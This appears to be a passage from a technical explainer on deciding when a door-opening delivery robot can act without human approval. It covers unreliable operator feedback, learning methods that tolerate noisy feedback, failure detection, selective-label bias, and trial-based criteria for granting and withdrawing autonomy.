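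A few planted failures would expose these shared errors. If three people each approved 75% of failures independently, all three would approve a given failure about 42% of the time, but these three do so 75% of the time. Adding someone with different evidence, such as a person standing at the door, also helps.

Asking three people about every door would triple the work, so this method suits recordings better than live requests. When a robot has only one helper, it can instead compare that helper's answers with its own beliefs, as Rosenthal and colleagues did.

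### Learning algorithms that expect mistakes

Some learning algorithms take imperfect feedback into account while the robot learns, instead of correcting it afterwards. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each "right" or "wrong" from a person as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm has a parameter C, the probability that a piece of feedback is consistent with the best policy. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is a good one is

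C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, is 0.8, then three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give a 98% probability that the action is right. Feedback has no effect when C is 0.5. The algorithm multiplies the probability from feedback by the one the program has learned from its own rewards.

Griffith and colleagues tested a method of learning from feedback in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 is the score of the same program without feedback and 1 is the best possible score, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger with constant and perfect feedback. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.22. The method still beat the program without feedback, although a rival method did better in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25.

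The formula assumes that the person knows the right answer and that errors creep in on the way to the robot. This doesn't fit a rubber-stamper, whose mistakes nearly all go in one direction. Suppose the robot always fails at a certain pull door, and the rubber-stamper approves 18 of 20 requests there. Δ, the number of approvals minus refusals, is then 16. Even if C, the assumed chance that each answer is correct, is as low as 0.55, the formula gives a 96% probability that opening the door is right. Using the two measured error rates instead, and starting from even odds, the odds become (0.99/0.90)¹⁸ × (0.01/0.10)² = 0.056 to 1, a probability of about 5%. The two refusals outweigh the 18 approvals because this operator refuses only 1% of attempts that would work, compared with 10% of those that would fail.

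A single noise rate has the same weakness. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports that its method learned from feedback with up to 40% noise on three tasks. The rubber-stamper is wrong about 37% of requests at door B, which is below that level, but wrongly approves nine out of ten requests where the robot would fail. A method that can learn despite random mistakes may not be able to learn despite mistakes concentrated in this way.

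People's accuracy also varies with the situation. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) therefore lets the learner's trust in a person depend on the situation. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) trains a neural network that treats the correct answer behind each piece of feedback as a hidden variable, much as Dawid and Skene do. On average, it matched or beat the comparison methods in simulation.

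Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, published in 2020, use the robot's results to decide which feedback to believe. Their method, REPaIR, records the highest total reward the robot has ever obtained in an episode that included a given action and piece of feedback. It converts this into a trust score between 0 and 1:

trust in positive feedback = (highest reward with this action − lowest on record) / (highest on record − lowest on record)

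Trust in negative feedback is 1 minus this value. The method keeps feedback with a high score, reverses feedback with a very low score and discards the rest.

In the simulated task, a program had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The researchers tested six levels of feedback quality, from correct in none of the states to correct in all of them. They added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to two versions of TAMER, the key-press method by Knox and Stone, and compared each with the original algorithm at various trust settings. REPaIR did at least as well as most versions of the original algorithm with the wrong trust setting at all six levels for Policy Shaping, and at five of the six for each version of TAMER. The researchers also ran each method five times on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup, and the average differences were consistent with the simulation. The feedback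 there came from an unreliable object detector, so the experiment provides little evidence about human mistakes.

REPaIR would probably work badly at door B. It scores an action by the best result that action has ever produced, which is reasonable in the paper's simulation because the same move always has the same effect. But a robot that opens a pull door 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. After one successful delivery, the method would start treating approvals as reliable at a door where the robot usually fails. Scoring actions by their average result would be safer. The method also needs a reward that correctly reflects success, so it suits a robot that already checks its results and uses feedback from people to learn faster.

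### Telling operator error from a missing feature

An operator's correct answers can also look like mistakes, as they do in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* when a robot can't tell push doors from pull doors.

Suppose the robot succeeds at 95% of push doors and 20% of pull doors, meets equal numbers of each, and records both as "closed door". The careful operator approves about 61% of these requests, as would someone who tossed a slightly biased coin. An engineer can tell them apart by showing each the same pictures again a few weeks later. The careful operator will almost always give the same answers, while the coin-tosser's will match only about 52% of the time.

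The two operators are even easier to tell apart by outcomes if the robot attempts a random sample of requests regardless of the operator's answer. With the careful operator, 93% of attempts succeed after an approval and only 3% after a refusal. With the coin-tosser, 57.5% succeed after either answer.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't supply the missing feature. Applied to the careful operator's answers at "closed doors", it returns 57.5%, which is the correct average across push and pull doors but wrong for each kind. The campus robot's feature search might find the missing feature. The search needs at least 30 recorded answers in a situation where the robot can't confidently predict the operator's answer, and it adds a feature only if doing so improves predictions on the quarter of the data held back for testing. The rubber-stamper is unlikely to trigger the search, because an operator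 who approves 99% of push doors and 92% of pull doors is easy to predict.

An engineer can fill this gap by testing each candidate feature against outcomes as well as answers:

| Example | Same answer when repeated? | Does the feature predict answers? | Does it predict outcomes? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or pull, careful operator | yes | yes | yes | add the feature |
| Door colour, superstitious operator | yes | yes | no | correct the operator |
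| Push or pull, coin-tossing operator | no | no | yes | drop the answers, add the feature |
| Push or pull, rubber-stamping operator | yes, nearly always an approval | barely | yes | drop the answers, add the feature |

Sometimes the robot has no sensor for the relevant feature. Basich and colleagues suggest that a related feature might stand in for it, such as door colour in a building where all the heavy doors are red, but warn that this could cause errors where the relationship doesn't hold. The operator may not be able to see the feature either, and then even the most attentive person will have a high q0 on planted cases. Before blaming the operator, the engineer should give the same cases to someone who can examine the door itself. If that person gets them right, the robot needs a better camera.

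## Checking outcomes before granting more autonomy

When approvals are too unreliable to correct, an engineer can use outcome checks instead. These record whether an action worked, independently of the operator's approval. A robot can use them to learn where it succeeds, if the checks are accurate and the checked attempts resemble those it would make on its own.

### Ways to check what happened

The competence-aware system already tracks which corridor the robot is in, so an engineer can check outcomes without new hardware. If the robot is in the next corridor 30 seconds after it pushed the door, the door probably opened. The engineer can also add a better sensor or have someone inspect the result later.

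| Check | What it records at a door | Mistake to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | the robot got through | a passer-by held the door |
| Switch on the door | the door opened | it closed again before the robot got through |
| Depth camera on a few robots | the width of the gap | none of those robots visits some of the doors |
| Later inspection | damage, or help from a passer-by | the inspector is in a hurry |

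Two checks are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. If a robot uses the same camera to check a glass door before and after pushing it, the robot may mistake the closed door for an open doorway both times.

### Introspective perception

Robots can also label many of their own mistakes. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) start with a perception algorithm, which turns sensor data into an estimate such as the distance to a wall. They add a second model, the introspection function, which uses the same data to predict how wrong the estimate will be. Training this model requires many examples of errors, which they collect without human labeling.

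One way to measure a robot's error is to compare its estimates with reference values from a better sensor. In one depth experiment, the robot estimated distances from a pair of ordinary cameras, and the error was the difference between those estimates and the readings from a Kinect depth camera. A fleet owner would need to fit the better sensor to only a few robots, because the others can use the trained model without it. A slow program that reprocesses the recordings overnight can also supply the reference values.

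The other method compares estimates over time. As a robot drives past a mark on a wall, it sees the mark from several positions and improves its estimate of the mark's location. It can then calculate where the mark should have appeared in an image and compare that with where the algorithm found it. In the experiment, the researchers kept this data only when the robot's estimated movement agreed with a laser scanner's measurements, so the method still relied on a better sensor.

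They tested the second method on visual SLAM, in which a robot uses camera images to map its surroundings and track its own position. Without being given a list of things that might cause errors, the robot learned to treat image points on its own shadow, shiny floors, glare and pedestrians as unreliable. In tests on a university campus, introspection raised the mean distance between tracking failures from 357 metres to 621 and cut the error in estimated movement from 9.2% to 5.9%. On KITTI, a standard set of road recordings where the original algorithm never lost track, the average error was 0.77% with or without introspection, so the benefit came from difficult scenes. On two simulated drives with fast turns, introspection made tracking failures more frequent because the robot rejected so many image points that too few remained.

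This approach doesn't require many serious failures. The robot's shadow disturbs a few image points on many ordinary drives, and the robot can learn from those small errors before the shadow ever makes it lose its way. A door robot could similarly learn from the force and duration of each push, including successful ones.

The introspection function uses the same picture as the algorithm whose failures it predicts, so both might fail together. Rabiee and Biswas answer that recognising a picture as too dark is easier than measuring distances in it. That is convincing for dark pictures but less so for unfamiliar ones, and every method they compared predicted failures less accurately in a simulated neighbourhood that was new to the models. A group of three networks had a slightly better F1 score than their method (0.72 against 0.69 in familiar surroundings), a measure that combines missed failures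 and false alarms, but took about 15 times as long to run. The engineer also has to retrain the introspection function whenever the perception algorithm changes.

### From perception errors to failed tasks

Misjudging a distance matters to a delivery only if it makes the robot crash or get stuck. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) therefore predicts failed journeys from perception errors. Its planner uses a map of places joined by paths, and each path has a travel time and a probability that the robot will get through.

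In the first stage of training, a depth camera labels perception errors. In the second, a human operator signals when navigation has failed, and the system labels the parts of the picture where it had predicted perception errors in the moments before each failure. One network examines all these parts together and another examines each one separately. The system predicts a failure only if both networks find a cause for it. People still supply some of the labels, but they report failures that have already happened instead of approving the robot based on what they expect to happen.

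While the robot works, it updates its belief about each path:

new log odds = log odds from the latest picture + previous log odds − starting log odds

Suppose the robot initially estimates a 5% chance that a corridor will cause a failure, and the picture from each of two drives, on its own, indicates a 40% chance. The robot's estimate rises to 40% after the first drive and 89% after the second. The formula treats the two pictures as independent evidence, which could make the robot overconfident if both show the same reflection in the same light.

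Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that counts past failures on each path:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed by counting failures | Catastrophic failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 against 3 |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 against 5 |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 against 9 |

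A catastrophic failure is one that a person cannot correct during the task, such as a collision. The counting planner has to fail at a place before it learns to avoid it. The real-robot tests were short, but introspection did better in all three.

The researchers tested the predictions by driving the simulated car along every path 50 times, whether or not the planner would have chosen it. The system correctly predicted more than 70% of failures of each kind, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked unlike anything in its training data. A classifier trained on whole camera images did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

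A robot that avoids situations where it predicts it will perform poorly gets less evidence about whether those predictions are right. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) avoids regions where the vehicle's perception is predicted to be unreliable, and in one version the vehicle backs up and turns away if no safe path remains. Turning away doesn't test whether the prediction was right.

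### Failure detectors for learned skills

A switch can detect that a door has opened but not whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, so researchers often have a vision-language model judge recordings of tasks like folding. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects.

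The judges did very well when success depended on which object had moved, so they could probably tell whether a door had swung open. They did badly when success depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to classify attempts as successful. Specialised failure detectors did worse than the general models they came from in every case the researchers could compare. Cropping the picture to the part that determined the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points.

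These scores can be compared with the operators' error rates, because balanced accuracy equals (q1 + 1 − q0) / 2. A score of 0.77 means that q1 − q0 is 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the careful operator and 0.09 for the rubber-stamper. An engineer who uses an automated judge to check outcomes therefore needs to measure its error rates, as they would a person's.

Other detectors monitor the robot during the attempt. *SAFE* (2025) uses the internal signals of vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. On simulated tasks that were new to the detector, its average ROC-AUC was 78%, so a failed attempt got a higher risk score than a successful one 78% of the time. The method sets its alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful attempts trigger false alarms. It does not guarantee a limit on missed failures, which matter more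 when an engineer is deciding whether a robot can work alone.

SAFE needs examples of failures for training, but *Progress Probes P²* (2026) learns how a task normally progresses from successful demonstrations alone, and raises an alarm when progress departs from that pattern. It reports results as good as or better than SAFE's. But a departure isn't always a failure, since the robot at door B may need a second push and still get through. *RAFAIL* (2026) treats telling harmless departures from failures as the central difficulty, and tracks only the relationships that matter to the task, such as the one between a gripper and the object it should hold.

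*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor called Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in one family of robot control programs. Sentinel combines a vision-language model with STAC, a check for erratic movements. When the SAFE researchers tested STAC alone, its average ROC-AUC on new tasks was only 65%. The two figures measure different things, and the second covers only one of Sentinel's two parts, but they are still a good reason to test a detector on the robot that will use it.

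### Why successes after approval mislead

Now suppose that the robot has a perfect outcome check at door B and works in verified autonomy with the careful operator. The figures for an average 100 requests are:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 58.8 | 4.0 | 62.8 |
| Refused | 1.2 | 36.0 | 37.2 |

The robot attempts only the requests its operator approves. With the careful operator, 58.8 / 62.8 = 93.6% of those attempts succeed, because the operator rejects nine out of ten requests that would have failed. If the robot acted alone, only 60% of its attempts would succeed. With the rubber-stamper, 59.4 / 95.4 = 62.3% succeed, which is close to 60% because this operator rejects few of the requests that would fail.

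The 93.6% success rate measures the robot and the careful operator working together, so it is a mistake to use it to decide whether the robot still needs the operator. An engineer who let the robot work alone because it succeeded more than 90% of the time would see its failure rate rise from 6.4% to 40%.

This problem gets its name from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper about bail by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes depend on the judge's decisions. The same thing happens with loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

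### What the approved attempts can establish

The outcomes still limit what the success rate could be. Write s for the share of all requests that the operator approved and the robot completed, r for the share that the operator refused, and x for the unknown success rate among the refused requests. Then

p = s + r·x

Since x is between 0 and 1, p is between s and s + r. With the careful operator at door B, p is between 58.8% and 58.8 + 37.2 = 96.0%.

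| Requests | Success rate among approved attempts | Bounds on the success rate alone | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A, careful operator | 99.5% | 93.1% to 99.5% | 95% |
| Door B, careful operator | 93.6% | 58.8% to 96.0% | 60% |
| Door B, rubber-stamping operator | 62.3% | 59.4% to 64.0% | 60% |

The distance between the upper and lower bounds on the robot's success rate equals the refusal rate, so a careful operator, who refuses more often, leaves the engineer knowing less about the robot. Preventing failures justifies that loss of information, but someone has to find out whether the refused actions would have succeeded before removing the operator.

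D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a similar result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, using the example of a small-loans company he once advised that wanted to automate its decisions. Repayment data showed who was right when the program would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no data when the program would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. Only the loans without data make the comparison between the program and the officers uncertain. Likewise, if the door robot learned to recognise a caught latch and declined 30 of the 37 requests that the operator refuses, only about 7 in every 100 requests would have an unknown result.

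### Narrowing the bounds

An engineer could assume that every refused attempt would have failed. At door B with the careful operator, this gives a nearly correct estimated success rate of 58.8%. At door A, the distrustful operator approves only 30% of the attempts that would work, so the estimate is 28.5% for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes a more careful version that fills in missing outcomes using cases where experts decide consistently. This would help with the careful operator, but it would still count consistent distrust as evidence against the robot.

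Another option, statistical reweighting, gives extra weight to approved attempts that resemble refused ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such methods often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. If operators refuse every request with a visibly caught latch, there are no approved attempts of that kind to reweight. To get a single estimate instead of bounds, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has to assume that the decisions don't depend on unrecorded information and that every kind of case has some chance of approval.

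Records from several operators can narrow the estimate of a robot's success rate more than one operator's record can. Suppose a dispatcher assigns requests at door B at random to the careful operator and to an impatient one who approves 80% of everything without looking. Of the impatient operator's requests, 48% end in success and 32% in failure, so the robot's success rate is between 48% and 68%. The careful operator's successes raise the lower bound to 58.8%, which leaves a range of about 9 percentage points. D'Amour describes combining the two groups of a randomised trial in this way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, but concludes that the conditions for an exact answer are too strong to expect in practice.

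The most direct remedy is to try some of the refused requests. Someone stands at door B, ready to stop the robot, while it attempts 50 requests chosen at random from those the careful operator refused. If 2 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on refused requests runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Given a long record of approved attempts, this narrows the bounds on the overall success rate at door B from 58.8–96.0% to roughly 59–64%. Fifty trials remove most of the uncertainty because it came from the refused requests.

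Some refused requests are too dangerous to try, for example when a child is standing behind the door. The engineer can simulate these, but has to check the simulation against real results first. That check has to include some of the real trials of refused requests, because nearly all of the careful operator's approved attempts have a free latch. A simulation could match every approved attempt and still be wrong about caught latches. Any requests that the engineer can neither try nor simulate reliably should still count as unknown in the bounds.

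### What an outcome check leaves out

Suppose the robot pushes door A, drives through and records a success. The push may also have loosened a hinge that breaks three weeks later. No check that day would reveal the damage, so someone has to inspect the doors and parcels regularly and compare doors the robot uses with doors it doesn't.

The door may also have narrowly missed somebody's face. If a near miss happens once in 100 openings and an injury once in 10,000, then 300 openings will include about three near misses and almost certainly no injury. Recording the closest distance to a person and the force of each push lets the engineer act before anyone gets hurt. Rabiee and Biswas's robot learned about serious tracking failures from small errors for much the same reason.

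Other problems can occur even when the robot opens the door successfully. It may hold a fire door open against the building's rules, or drive into an exam. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues note in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* that the list of allowed autonomy levels can include legal and ethical limits. A person who knows the building can identify these limits, which a door sensor can't detect.

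### Separate records of permission and success

An operator may be right to refuse an attempt that would have worked. The robot should therefore record what it can do separately from what it is allowed to do, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for evidence of incompetence or a success for permission.

The permission record should state who allowed the action, at which doors and times, at which level of autonomy, and until when. The success record should list each attempt, its result, how the result was checked, the software version, and whether an operator screened the request first. Without the screening entry, an engineer can't separate the 93.6% figure from the 60% figure.

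| | Action permitted | Action not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reliable enough | it may act alone | it must not act alone, but the refusals don't count against its ability |
| Robot not reliable enough | it asks first or hands over | it hands over |

The competence-aware system's autonomy profile already provides most of a permission record, but the system has no success record because its outcome model doesn't change with experience. Basich and colleagues treat recognising failure as a separate research problem, although they mention that a system might also improve by updating the outcome model directly.

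With two records, the robot still obeys every refusal but doesn't count it as a failed attempt. It therefore keeps its protection against dangers it can't perceive, such as black ice. The only extra work for the operator could be choosing between two refusal buttons, "won't work" and "not allowed". Operators will sometimes press the wrong one, so their answers can suggest what to test but shouldn't replace a trial.

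### Setting the conditions for promotion

Before a robot starts to act alone, the engineer should write down what counts as success, which doors and conditions the decision covers, how many trials the robot will make and how many failures are acceptable. Setting these criteria afterwards makes the test too easy to pass. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts on average has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without failing. If the engineer may run the test up to ten times and report the best run, that chance rises to about 40%.

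The trials should be a random sample of the requests the robot would face when working alone, including those an operator would refuse. A person at the door can stop the robot before it causes harm, but each intervention counts as a failure. The trials should also be independent. Three hundred pushes at one door in an afternoon share the same light, battery and latch, so the engineer should spread them over different days, loads and robots.

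The number of trials follows from the failure rate that the engineer wants to rule out. If the true rate is f, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Navasardyan and colleagues report that researchers typically compare robot control programs on 20 to 30 real trials. At the same confidence level, 30 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10%.

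A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good robots. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the engineer allows one failure, the same 1% limit requires about 475 trials, and allowing two requires about 630. The engineer has to choose between these plans before the trials start.

Trials alone aren't enough for rare injuries, because ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 openings without an injury. The engineer has to reduce that risk directly, such as by limiting how hard the robot can push.

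### Applying the procedure to both doors

A 1% limit on failures of any kind would be too strict for door A. The robot fails there in 5% of attempts, so it has about a one in five million chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. But most of these failures only leave the robot in front of a shut door. The engineer could set separate limits, allowing up to 10% of attempts to fail in any way but no more than 1% to fail harmfully, for example by trapping someone's foot.

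With 300 trials at each door, the robot meets the first limit if it fails no more than 21 times, and the second if no failure is harmful.

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 300 unfiltered trials | 15 | 120 |
| Chance of having 21 or fewer | about 95% | practically none |
| Decision, if no failure is harmful | eligible to act alone | not eligible |

At door B, the engineer could stop the test at the 22nd failure, which would probably come after about 55 attempts. If the engineer instead used 300 attempts that the careful operator had approved, the expected number of failures would be 19, and the robot would pass the test about seven times in ten, even though it would still fail 40% of the time when it works alone.

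Until something changes at door B, the robot should ask the careful operator before each attempt. If the operator is the rubber-stamper, it should leave the door to a person. The least-cost calculation favoured unsupervised autonomy there, but the limit on failures rules it out. If the robot later learns to recognise a caught latch, the engineer can run a new test on the requests where the robot classifies the latch as free. The robot's own detector must select these requests so that its mistakes about the latch appear in the results.

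After the robot passes the test at door A, it still needs permission to open that door alone. Gated exploration can produce the request, but the robot should make it only after passing. Someone responsible for the building should answer it, not the operator who approves the daily requests. That person might allow unsupervised openings during the day and forbid them at night.

### Returning to a lower level

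Operators give few or no signals when a robot works unsupervised, so the outcome checks have to continue after the robot is granted more autonomy. The engineer should also decide in advance what will end the robot's unsupervised operation.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One harmful failure | return to asking at every door of that type |
| Eleven failures in a block of 100 openings | return to asking at that door |
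| New software, new hardware or a change to the door | run new trials before acting alone again |
| The outcome check stops working | act only under supervision until someone repairs it |
| Someone withdraws permission, or it expires | stop acting alone at once |

If door A keeps its 5% failure rate, only about 1% of 100-opening blocks will contain eleven or more failures. If the rate rises to 20%, more than 99% of blocks will. If door A's latch starts sticking as often as door B's, the robot will probably reach its eleventh failure in fewer than 30 openings.

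Once the robot goes back to asking for approval, its results again depend on which requests the operator allows, so a month of successes with the careful operator wouldn't justify another increase in autonomy. The robot would first have to pass a new set of unfiltered trials.
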